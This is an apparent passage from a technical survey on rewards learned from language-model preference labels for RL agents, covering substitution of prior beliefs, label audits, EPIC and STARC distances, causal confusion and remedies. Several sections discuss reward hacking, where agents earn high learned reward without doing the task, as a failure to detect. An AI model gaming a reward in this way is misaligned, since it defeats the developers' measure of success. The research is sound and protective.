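The most direct test is to build an environment that looks familiar but behaves differently. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Minecraft-like game Crafter. In its altered worlds, the names stay the same, but cows may attack the player, lava may be harmless, and mining stone may produce diamonds. A program checks that a player can still unlock all 22 achievements and that the world contains enough resources. The researchers tested seven such worlds, which changed the terrain, survival conditions, crafting rules or some combination of these.

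All the baseline agents did worse in the altered worlds than in ordinary Crafter, by an amount that depended on the kind and number of changes. Several of these agents ran on a GPT-4 model from early 2024 that read text descriptions of the screen. False expectations about cows and lava could explain their results, but aren't necessarily the cause.

However, two of the baselines, PPO and DreamerV3, use no language model. Tang and colleagues trained both from scratch in each world for a million steps, so neither had earlier training about cows to unlearn. Both also did worse in the altered worlds, most likely because those worlds are harder. Added difficulty could therefore explain part of the drop for the GPT-4 agents too.

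Language models can adapt to such worlds when they have a record of their own mistakes. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict whether each action would succeed, compared the predictions with what happened, and turned the lessons into rules written as code. In one case, the agent learned from a failed attempt that it needed a different pickaxe. The agent's success rate on Mars was 16% to 52% higher than those of earlier methods. It learned unfamiliar rules despite the familiar names, but it needed evidence from the environment. Models have improved a great deal since both studies, and a current one might adapt with less help.

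Kwon and colleagues came closer to testing a labeller in this way. In one version of their games, they shuffled the payoffs so that each pair of actions led to a different result than usual. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual betrayal might give both players the good payoff that normally comes from cooperating. GPT-3's labels became less accurate for most objectives. Stating the objective raised accuracy by 48 percentage points with the usual payoffs and by 36 with the shuffled ones.

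The researchers suspect that GPT-3's training data included these games and that it answered as if the familiar payoffs still applied. The prompt listed every payoff, so a lack of information can't be the reason. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested judges with replaced reference answers, older models showed the same weakness and GPT-5 showed hardly any of it, so a current labeller might well handle shuffled payoffs correctly.

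A test of this kind needs a rule that affects which outcome is better, and the lava rule in Pinductor's experiments doesn't. In half of Pinductor's runs on the lava task, the final program treated lava as an obstacle that blocks the way, while in the true environment the agent can step into it and the episode ends. Those runs earned an average reward of 0.46, compared with 0.51 for runs with an exactly correct program. Stepping into lava is pointless under either rule, so the mistake didn't change the best action. An experimenter who made this change to an environment and saw no effect on the agent would have learned nothing about substitution.

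The labeller's input must also reveal the new rule. In Block, the gripper stops at the end of the row. The 780 steps of example play include no attempt to move past the end, so they are equally consistent with a row that wraps around. If someone changed the row to wrap around, the examples would stay the same, and nothing in them would lead the language model to change its answer.

A useful first step is therefore to compare the labeller's input before and after the rule change. If the text is identical, the labeller cannot detect the change, so there is no need to query it. For a labeller that reads single captions, this comparison is enough for many rules, including the colour of the door in Door Key.

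### Crossing the two changes

Renaming objects and changing the rules are most informative when done together. Suppose a room contains a locked door, a key and a stone. Under the usual rule only the key opens the door, and under the altered rule only the stone does. Before each comparison, the labeller reads a log of ten earlier attempts at the door, from which it can tell which object works. It then chooses between holding the key and holding the stone. In half of the comparisons, randomly chosen letters replace the words "key" and "stone" throughout the log and the captions.

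The table shows how often four imaginary labellers choose the object that opens the door. All the numbers are invented.

| Labeller | Real names, usual rule | Real names, altered rule | Letters, usual rule | Letters, altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ignores the log and prefers keys | 95% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| B follows the log | 95% | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| C follows the log but gets confused by letters | 95% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
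| D often trusts the names over the log | 95% | 55% | 93% | 93% |

Labeller A shows complete substitution. It gives the same answers under both rules, so its accuracy drops from 95% to 5% when the rule is reversed. A score far below 50% is a strong sign of substitution, because a labeller that only lacked information would guess and get about half the answers right.

Renaming the objects without also altering the rule would not distinguish labeller A from labeller C, since both fall from 95% to 50% after the renaming. The difference matters because C follows the rules of the environment and only needs better names, while A would mislead an agent as soon as the rules differed from its assumptions.

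Renaming alone can also miss a labeller's reliance on background knowledge. Labeller D loses only two points when letters replace the names, but with the real names and the altered rule it is right only 55% of the time, because its background knowledge often overrides the log. The older judges made a similar mistake when they rejected a surprising reference answer.

The columns with letters also help to separate background knowledge from difficulty, which the results on Mars could not do. The altered rule lowers D's accuracy by 40 points with real names and not at all with letters, so the names account for the whole loss. If another labeller lost 20 points in both cases, the altered rule would probably just be harder to work out. Subtracting one loss from the other doesn't work for A and C, because they already guess when given letters and have little accuracy left to lose. Their results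 with real names have to be compared directly.

With 100 comparisons per cell, chance can move a score near 50% by about 10 points in either direction, so small differences in such a table aren't evidence of a real effect. The logs and room layouts also need to vary, because repeating one question 100 times gives little more information than asking it once.

Adding a condition in which the prompt states that the stone opens the door can show why a labeller fails. If the labeller then chooses the stone, it had the right goal but a wrong belief about which object opens the door. If it still chooses the key, it may prefer keys even when they don't open the door, or it may ignore the statement.

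The final step is to train an agent on the labels from each cell. The agent should not receive the environment reward, because it could then learn the altered rule from experience, which would hide the fault in the labels. Under the altered rule, an agent trained on A's labels would fetch the key and never get through the door, and one trained on B's labels would fetch the stone. Comparing the fitted rewards directly requires a statistical test, because even two fits to the same labels differ slightly.

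None of the experiments above applied this full test to a reward fitted to preferences. The zero-knowledge prompt in Motif changed neither the game's name nor its rules. GPT-3 judged outcomes directly, and the language models in Pinductor, *Lomekwi* and *Mars* wrote rules or chose actions. The nearest result is the Wordle variant with an altered colour code from Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues. It changed a rule and then stated the change, so it covers the comparison with real names and the extra condition. The remaining conditions would be easy to add in a small grid such as Door Key, because a program could rename two objects and swap what they do.

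## Checking the learned reward against what happens in the environment

A developer can't change the rules of a commercial website or the physics of a real kitchen, so tests with altered names and rules are not always possible. Other checks work in the unaltered environment and can find wrong labels, badly fitted rewards and agents that only appear to succeed. They can't prove or rule out substitution, because that depends on what the reward would have been under other rules. Checking the labels first makes sense because it takes little work and doesn't require a trained agent.

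### Auditing the labels

The simplest audit compares a sample of labels with correct answers. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues did this in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024) for KeyRoom, a text version of the key-and-door task built on NetHack. They collected 256 single moves by a random player. A person marked 171 of them as achieving a subgoal (picking up the key or unlocking the door) and 85 as achieving neither. Language models then judged the same moves from the screens before and after each move. One prompt listed the two subgoals, and another asked the model to work out subgoals from its knowledge of NetHack.

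The researchers ranked the models by F1 score, which combines the share of reported subgoals that were real with the share of real subgoals that the model reported. Balanced accuracy, calculated here from their published counts, is the average of a model's accuracy on moves that achieved a subgoal and its accuracy on moves that didn't. The results are for full game screens.

| Judge | F1, subgoals given | F1, not given | Balanced accuracy, subgoals given | Balanced accuracy, not given |
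|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 64% | 57% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.82 | 73% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 72% | 60% |
| Always answers "yes" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |

Without the list, the two Llama models scored only slightly better than a judge that approved every move would have (last row). This casts doubt on Pignatelli and colleagues' conclusion that the models came close to human performance without it. Llama 3 70B found nearly all the real subgoals without the list, but it also approved 66 of the 85 moves that achieved neither subgoal, compared with 3 when it had the list.

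These false positives would matter more in training, where most moves achieve nothing. If one move in 100 achieves a subgoal, Llama 3 70B without the list would give about 80 false rewards for each correct one. The researchers trained no agents, so the actual effect is unknown. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

Some of the false positives may come from a different idea of what counts as a subgoal rather than from misreading the screen. The models often counted walking to an object as a subgoal, but the human annotator did not. An auditor therefore needs to read the labelling model's explanations as well as count its errors.

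Another weakness of human auditors is that they share much of the labeller's background knowledge. A person who reads only "you hold the key" and "your hands are empty" will prefer holding the key, just as the labeller does, even if the key doesn't fit the door. High agreement then shows only that the person and the labeller expect the same thing.

In a simulator, the auditor can instead check a label by saving the two states, letting a competent agent play 20 episodes from each, and comparing the average environment reward. In the earlier Door Key example, the agent would succeed in about 18 episodes with the key and 10 without it, which supports the label. If the key doesn't fit, the agent would fail in all 40 episodes, which contradicts the label. This check requires an agent that can sometimes reach the goal, and the result applies only to agents of similar ability.

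### Comparing the reward with the environment reward and with value

Once the reward is fitted, a developer can calculate its correlation with the environment reward. A low correlation is weak evidence of a bad learned reward when the environment reward is sparse. Suppose an agent in Door Key reaches the goal in 20 steps and holds the key for the last 12. The environment reward is zero on the first 19 steps and 0.82 on the last. A learned reward of 2 on each step with the key and 0 on the others has a correlation of only 0.19 with the environment reward, even though the key is useful.

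Value is a better standard than the environment reward because it includes later success. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that the learned reward correlated more strongly with value than with the environment reward in Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World. The correlation with value grew as the policy improved, but it was weaker in NetHack and Meta-World than in Wordle.

Value estimates should count only the environment reward. If they come from an agent trained on the learned reward and also count that reward, they will correlate with it partly by construction.

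Substitution can occur even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose a room contains a key and a stone, and only one of them opens the door. The labeller always prefers the key.

| What the agent holds | Learned reward | Value if the key opens the door | Value if the stone opens the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Stone | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Correlation with the learned reward** | | **1** | **−0.5** |

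In the ordinary room, the learned reward has a correlation of 1 with value, although the labeller has no information about this door, because its general belief about keys happens to be right there. Relying on general beliefs proved a weakness in practice when Wordle's colour code was altered, as the correlation was poor until the prompt explained the new rules.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher the less a language model expects a text. It was 6.97 for a description of the altered Wordle rules and 5.06 for a description of the usual ones. Perplexity is easy to measure and can suggest that an environment is unfamiliar to the model, but the gap here was small, and wording also affects perplexity. A description the model expects can also be false in a particular environment.

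A reward that correlates highly with value can still be unsafe to optimise. The agent can get stuck collecting reward at a useful intermediate state, as in the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Correlating raw rewards has another drawback. Two rewards can look different and still lead to the same best policies, for example if one is a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. Its first step puts each reward $R$ into a standard form:

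$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The term $m(s)$ is the average reward for a move from state $s$ when both the action and the next state are random, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. Adding potential-based shaping to $R$ doesn't change $C$, because the extra terms cancel. The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

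$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

For example, an agent can be inside or outside a room, with a discount factor γ of 0.5. Reward A is 1 for entering the room and 0 otherwise. Reward B doubles reward A and then adds a shaping term, with a potential of 0 outside and −2 inside. Leaving the room gives 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 − (−2) = 2 under reward B.

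| Move | Reward A | Reward B | A in standard form | B in standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| Enter | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Leave | 0 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Stay inside | 0 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

We calculate the standard form of reward A for entering by averaging over the two possible next states. The average reward is 0.5 from outside, 0 from inside and 0.25 overall, which gives 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The raw rewards have a correlation of 0. In standard form, every entry for B is twice the entry for A, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Under both rewards, the best policy is to keep entering and leaving the room.

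EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that don't show in an agent's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. In one of their grids, two rewards had the same best policy when every move worked as intended, but different best policies when the agent could slip. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27.

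The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which transitions the calculation covers. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Moves by a random agent | Moves by an expert | Mixture of both | True return of an agent trained on it |
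|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks almost perfect on the expert's moves because the expert never goes near the distant spot. A developer should therefore calculate the reward distance on varied data, and again on the trained agent's own moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that calculating EPIC exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments, so larger ones require sampling.

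Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. It is $16 D_{\text{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$ multiplied by the size of the reward and a factor for how well the data cover the best policies. With γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.05 and both multipliers equal to 1, the limit is 80, while an agent that earns 1 on every step has a total return of 100.

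EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, so it can count differences on transitions that never happen. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do use them. One version replaces EPIC's standard form with

$$c(s,a) = \bar R(s,a) + \gamma\,\bar V(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the value under $R$ of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. The terms $\bar R(s,a)$ and $\bar V(s,a)$ are the average reward and the average value of the next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, calculated with the environment's real transition probabilities. The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

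Two reward functions might differ only in the value they assign when a blue key opens a red door. EPIC gives a positive distance between them if its data include that transition. STARC gives a distance of 0 while the key doesn't fit the lock, because the agent can never make that transition. If the lock is changed so that the key fits, the STARC distance may become positive, even though neither reward function has changed.

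Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that it bounds the worst possible loss from above and below. In small random environments, its correlation with the actual loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates can be poor in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards as expected, with the opposite reward furthest away at 1.71.

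Neither distance shows where a reward came from. If a developer adds the labeller's scores to the environment reward as a potential, the combined reward is at distance 0 from the environment reward even when every label is wrong. The two rewards do have the same best policies, but the distance doesn't measure whether the labels are right. Any fault in the environment reward, such as the flawed success check in the oracle task, also affects the comparison.

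When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Such agreement is weaker evidence when all the labels come from language models, because those models learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes.

### Baselines that separate the sources of success

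An agent trained on a model's labels may do well because of the labels or because of other parts of the system. Three baselines help separate these explanations. Each changes only the labels and keeps the same pairs of observations, reward network and training settings.

| Baseline | Where the labels come from | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth labels | A program that uses the environment's own records | The effect of the labeller's errors |
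| Shuffled labels | The original labels, reassigned to pairs at random | The contribution of the labels' content |
| Name-only labels | The labeller, given only the environment's name and a list of possible events | The contribution of what the labeller saw of this environment |

In Door Key, the environment reward for a single observation is zero everywhere except at the goal, so ground-truth labels based on it would nearly all be ties. The program should compare estimated values instead, for example by playing on from each state as in the label audit. If an agent trained on these labels still fails, the fault lies in fitting the reward, using it or training the agent, and a better labeller won't fix it. Agents trained on a model's labels can do better than this baseline. In the robot-arm experiments by Wu and colleagues, agents trained on a vision-language model's labels did better on average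 than those trained on labels calculated from the environment reward.

Shuffling the labels removes the connection between an observation and its label, but leaves any benefit from the message count or from extra exploration. The fitted scores will be almost equal, because no observation is preferred more often than another except by chance. If the system rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, as Motif does, it magnifies these chance differences into a random reward as large as the original. A useful variation is to fit the original labels and shuffle the scores among the messages, which preserves the range of rewards exactly.

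The name-only baseline is the closest of the three to a test for substitution, and it is most useful when the labeller normally sees long trajectories or logs. If removing them makes no difference to the agent, they probably added little to the labels. The baseline would hardly differ from Motif, whose labeller already sees only the game's name, some instructions and two captions. The list of events also reveals something about the environment, such as that it contains a locked door, so a stricter version would ask the labeller to predict the events as well.

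In an invented example, the success rates are 85% with ground-truth labels, 70% with the normal labeller, 66% with name-only labels and 30% with shuffled labels. The labeller's errors lower the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the content of its labels raises it by 40. The name and the list alone could account for 36 of those 40 points, which leaves 4 for the labeller's observations of the environment. With ten training runs per condition and a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, the margin of error on a difference is about 13 points, so those 4 points could easily be due to chance.

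Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained on human-designed rewards, but they did not report shuffled-label or name-only baselines. Their results show that the labels worked well, but not how much of that success the labeller could have achieved knowing only the environment's name.

### Watching the agent and scoring it independently

Correct labels don't guarantee a correct reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons per task. A program made every label from the true reward, so all the labels were correct. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

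| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned score of the agent trained on learned reward | Learned score of the agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 | 3 |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 | 10 |

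The last two columns help to distinguish a faulty reward from a failure in training. In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse agent a higher score than the better one, so the reward was wrong. In a separate simulated running task, the better agent scored higher (816 against 191), so the likely problem was that training failed to find the best behaviour. The comparison requires a good agent or a human demonstration.

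In this failure, called causal confusion, the learned reward relies on something that merely accompanies success in the training data. In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of bringing it closer to the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the agent folded its arm and spun.

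Held-out pairs didn't reveal the error because they came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs. The EPIC distance, which measures how far a learned reward is from the true one, had the same limitation when computed on the labelled data. In one comparison by Tien and colleagues, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on that data (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the states the trained agents visited (0.71 against 0.60).

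Missing information can cause the problem too. When the feeding reward's input left out the food, the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. With complete input to the reward, it succeeded 97% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the low success rate came from the reward's missing input. Captions that leave out the map or the hero's health create a similar risk.

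A developer can look for such errors by checking which inputs change the score. Tien and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each input would raise or lower the learned reward, which exposed the reward for speed. For captions, a simple equivalent is to lengthen a message without changing its meaning and see whether the score changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states that, for chatbots, features that don't affect the true reward, such as length or style, should not affect the learned one.

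Later studies deliberately planted misleading cues. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduced six grid tasks. In one, the agent must fetch a key. Most keys are yellow during training, but they can be any colour during testing. In another, the agent must cross lava while carrying a glass of water, which becomes still whenever the agent stops, whether or not it has reached the goal. The standard method's average return on that task was 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. In some runs the agent learned the goal and in others it learned to keep the water still, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the reward is right. Choosing informative comparisons and sorting the trajectories into a full ranking raised the average to 17.7, but the statistical evidence for an improvement across the tasks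 was modest.

The same confusion occurs with text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model to pick the odd one out from lists of five foods. When four of the five foods in the training lists were always fruits, the model apparently learned to prefer anything that wasn't a fruit. On lists from other categories, it often did no better than guessing.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box", and makes the fitted preference depend on the part of the trajectory's representation that matches the reason. When the researchers swapped the colours that had accompanied size during training, reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods. Language-model labellers often write reasons anyway, so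 this would be easy to try with them. A reason such as "because keys open doors" can stop the reward from relying on the key's colour, but it can't show whether a particular key opens a particular door.

The final check is a measure of success that was not used to produce the labels or the reward. It should come from the environment's records, and the developer should keep it out of the labeller's prompt and never use it to choose between versions of the reward. In Door Key, a program could record whether the door opened, whether the agent reached the goal, and how long it stood still with the key. An agent that collects a high learned reward without opening the door has failed, whatever the cause. Passing the check shows that the agent has learned to do the task, but its reward may still reflect only the labeller's prior belief that keys open doors.

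## Making the labels depend on evidence from the environment

The table matches remedies to the faults that tests can reveal in the learned reward. Its third column shows whether each remedy could make the labels change when the environment's rules change.

| Fault | Remedy | Could the labels follow a changed rule? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeller misreads what it sees | Fine-tune it on captions | Only if the captions record outcomes | About 100 captions |
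| It has wrong beliefs about the rules | Show it records of play | Yes, if the records reveal the rule | Varied records and longer prompts |
| It contradicts itself | Ask repeatedly and reward differences between scores | No | Five to ten times as many queries |
| It writes faulty reward code | Revise the code after trial runs | Partly, through the success rate | Up to 1,500 extra episodes |
| Its forecasts end up in the reward | Fit reward and value separately | No, but the forecasts stay out of the reward | Many comparisons of multi-step paths |
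| It makes the same mistake every time | Correct it with a few true labels | Yes, if those labels come from outcomes | Extra play or human time |
| Its reward outweighs success | Lower the reward's weight during training | No | Slower learning if the weight falls too early |

### Captions for a labeller that misreads the scene

In Meta-World's sweep-into task, a robot arm has to sweep a puck into a hole. Agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. PaliGemma also had a high perplexity (16.03) on captions describing the task's images. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues took both results as signs that the model understood the images poorly. They had GPT-4o write captions for such images, then fine-tuned PaliGemma to produce the matching captions.

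A few passes over about 100 captioned images were enough for a significant gain. The study shows this gain in a chart whose axis ends at about 70% success, but doesn't state the final figure. PaliGemma kept nearly all of its general abilities. Its scores on four standard tests of image understanding moved within a range of roughly five percentage points, and its score on questions about diagrams improved.

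The researchers also fine-tuned PaliGemma to control the arm directly by imitating an expert. Whenever this significantly improved its performance on the task, its scores on the general tests collapsed. They suggest that this kind of fine-tuning can still be the better choice when only performance on the task matters.

The captions helped PaliGemma recognise what was in an image, but the knowledge in them came partly from GPT-4o. Having GPT-4o label the preferences directly would be a useful control, because it would show whether PaliGemma had learned anything that the stronger model couldn't supply. Captions of single images also don't show what happens next. If someone covered the hole with glass, GPT-4o might well write the same captions, and PaliGemma would still prefer images with the puck near the hole. A caption such as "the puck is beside the hole, and all 20 attempts from here failed"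 would contain evidence about the rule, but that evidence would have to come from the simulator's records.

### Records of play for a labeller with wrong beliefs

A labeller with wrong beliefs about the rules needs to see what actions do. *From Laws to Motivation* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) extracted this evidence from records of the game Crafter. Each record gives the state before an action, the action and the state afterwards. Human players supplied ten successful and ten failed attempts at each of the game's 22 achievements. The language model DeepSeek-V2 first guessed from general knowledge what each action does, then revised its guess after reading the records, producing a list of each action's requirements, drawbacks and benefits.

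The researchers gave this list to a language-model agent, which scored 12.9 on a measure that combines the success rates on all 22 achievements. The same agent scored 8.4 with information from the paper that introduced Crafter, and 2.0 with only the names of the actions. That paper leaves out the recipes for making tools, so part of the list's advantage came from facts that a complete manual would also contain.

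DeepSeek-V2 also turned the list into reward code for a conventional agent, which earned a point the first time it tried each action in a state where the code classed that action as possible. This agent scored 9.7%, or 12.3% with a penalty for attempting impossible actions, while human experts scored 50.5%. An agent rewarded only for its health scored 0.9%, but the results list zero training steps for it, so it is a poor baseline. A better baseline would be an agent trained with reward code written from DeepSeek-V2's first guesses, which would show how much the records contributed.

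In the published code, evidence from the environment can also fail to affect the reward. The list correctly states that collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe, but the code only checks whether the inventory has an entry called "stone_pickaxe", which it always does, even when the agent has none. The agent can therefore earn the point for trying to mine iron even without the pickaxe.

The experiments used Crafter's normal rules, so they don't show whether the records would correct false assumptions from the language model's training. The closest test is the wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks in Minecraft. The extracted list has Crafter's recipe instead, one piece of wood with a table nearby. But DeepSeek-V2's training data may have included text about Crafter, so the recipe may not have come from the records. The best evidence with altered rules is still WALL-E 2.0's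 success in the Mars worlds, but that agent chose actions rather than labelling preferences.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues found that the variety of the records strongly affected what DeepSeek-V2 could infer. They mention that the model might wrongly conclude that a pickaxe needs two pieces of wood. This could easily happen if every successful player had at least two pieces. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, but a single success with one piece would.

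For a labeller in Door Key, the records could be a log of earlier attempts to open doors, including failures with a key of the wrong colour. The reward network must then receive the colours too. Suppose the key opens the door in half the rooms. A well-informed labeller always prefers holding the key in those rooms and reports a tie in the others. A network that receives only "you hold the key" and "your hands are empty" is trained on an average preference of 75% for holding the key, so it learns a reward gap of ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 1.1 in every room, including those where the key doesn't open the door.

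### Repeated questions for a labeller that contradicts itself

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues scale the reward by how consistently the labeller answers. They show the labeller two successive states, $a$ and $b$, and ask it the same question several times. If it picks $b$ in a fraction $c$ of its answers, that preference gets a weight of $c$ in the cross-entropy loss, and for a single pair the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln(c/(1-c))$. The gap is 2.2 when nine answers out of ten pick $b$, 0.4 when six do, and zero when the answers are evenly split.

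The agent's reward for moving from one state to the next is the difference between their scores. A step that the labeller can't judge gets a reward of about zero, whereas using the score itself as the reward would give the step an arbitrary value. In most of their experiments, the researchers also subtracted a small penalty per step, and they found that the difference-based reward was much less sensitive to its size.

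They tested the method on grids with no locked door, one locked door (Lock) and two (MultiLock). With one query per pair, it learned fastest when the labels came from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, which ranked 89% to 100% of pairs correctly. Mixtral and Llama 3 8B ranked 54% to 65% of pairs correctly on the two locked grids, and every method failed on those grids when using their labels. Asking Mixtral five times per pair gave the best results in each of the four environments where they tried it, with the largest improvement on Lock.

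The researchers also added random errors to correct labels on MultiLock. When only 60% of the answers were right, querying each pair ten times raised the average return over three training runs from zero to nearly the best possible. Probability explains much of this improvement. If the ten answers are independent, the majority is right for 63% of pairs, wrong for 17% and tied for 20%, whereas a single answer is wrong for 40%.

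Contradictory answers count as ties here, whereas Tu and colleagues found it better to discard them. The two findings may be compatible, because they compared whole trajectories, and trajectories labelled as tied can still differ in quality. A tie between two neighbouring states only means that the step earns no reward.

Repeated labelling doesn't reduce a consistent error. If the labeller prefers the blue key ten times out of ten, picking it up earns the largest possible reward even when the door is red. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes a related safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the estimate is uncertain. This also misses consistent errors if uncertainty is measured by disagreement between several networks, because networks trained on the same false labels will usually agree.

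### Trial runs for faulty reward code

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied a related method in which a language model writes the reward as code instead of labelling preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, an agent trained on it for 500 episodes, and a program checked the results. The program issued a warning about reward hacking if the reward was high but the success rate was below 20%, and a warning that the reward was too weak if the reward was low and the success rate was below 10%. Haiku then received its code, the results, the warnings and a list of common mistakes, and revised the code up to three times. A new agent trained on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

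The table shows success rates averaged over ten runs. In the KeyCorridor grid, the agent has to find a key and search the rooms along a corridor. In LavaGap, it has to get past lava.

| Reward | Door Key (8×8) | KeyCorridor | LavaGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% | 64.4% |
| Code from a single attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Code after revisions | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
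| Code written by people | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

The single-attempt figure for Door Key averages runs that nearly always succeeded with runs that nearly always failed. One failed function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Across five agents trained on each of five functions, the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation. On LavaGap, even the revised code did worse than adding no reward.

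Several controls show that the warnings themselves were only part of the remedy:

| Information for the revision | Door Key (8×8) | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues then supplied the same list and a full description of the interface at the first attempt. They compared first attempts with revisions for three models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On Door Key, Claude Opus 5 already reached 91% at the first attempt and DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 99.5%. A procedure that wrote two functions, kept the better one and tried two revisions did at least as well as the diagnostic method on the same budget.

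So general advice about writing rewards, which is background knowledge, may have helped as much as evidence from the trial runs. That evidence was also coarse, since a 5% success rate indicates that something is wrong but not whether the key fits the door. The key always fits in these tasks, so the results can't show whether the method would correct a false belief about it.

The evidence can also mislead the model. In a simulated hopping task with no success signal, the program recorded every trial as a failure and warned of reward hacking each time. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The resulting agents scored 525, while agents trained for as long on the environment reward alone scored 882.

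The same check would be easy to apply to a reward fitted to preferences. If the learned reward is high but success is low, a developer could collect new comparisons from those trial runs and include each run's outcome in the labeller's prompt.

### Fitting the goal and the forecast separately

Even if a labeller's false belief can't be corrected, a learner may be able to keep it out of the reward. The bootstrapped-return model scores a path by its reward plus the value of its last state, so the learner can fit separate reward and value functions to the same labels. An agent then trains on the reward function alone.

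Making the labels depend on evidence from the environment requires comparisons between paths that contain actual steps, unlike Motif's labels on single observations. The most useful pairs end in the same state. In Door Key, for instance, one path picks up the key and puts it down again, while the other turns left and then right. Both end with the agent facing the key on the floor. If the labeller favours having the key only because it opens the door, it has no reason to prefer either path, so the fitted reward for holding the key is zero. A preference for the first path means that the labeller favours holding the key for its own sake.

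The method needs a lot of data. The simulation by Marklund and Van Roy used about 15,000 comparisons to estimate only 25 rewards and 25 values, or about 300 comparisons for each number estimated. A game like NetHack has far too many states to estimate each one separately, so a neural network would have to generalise between them.

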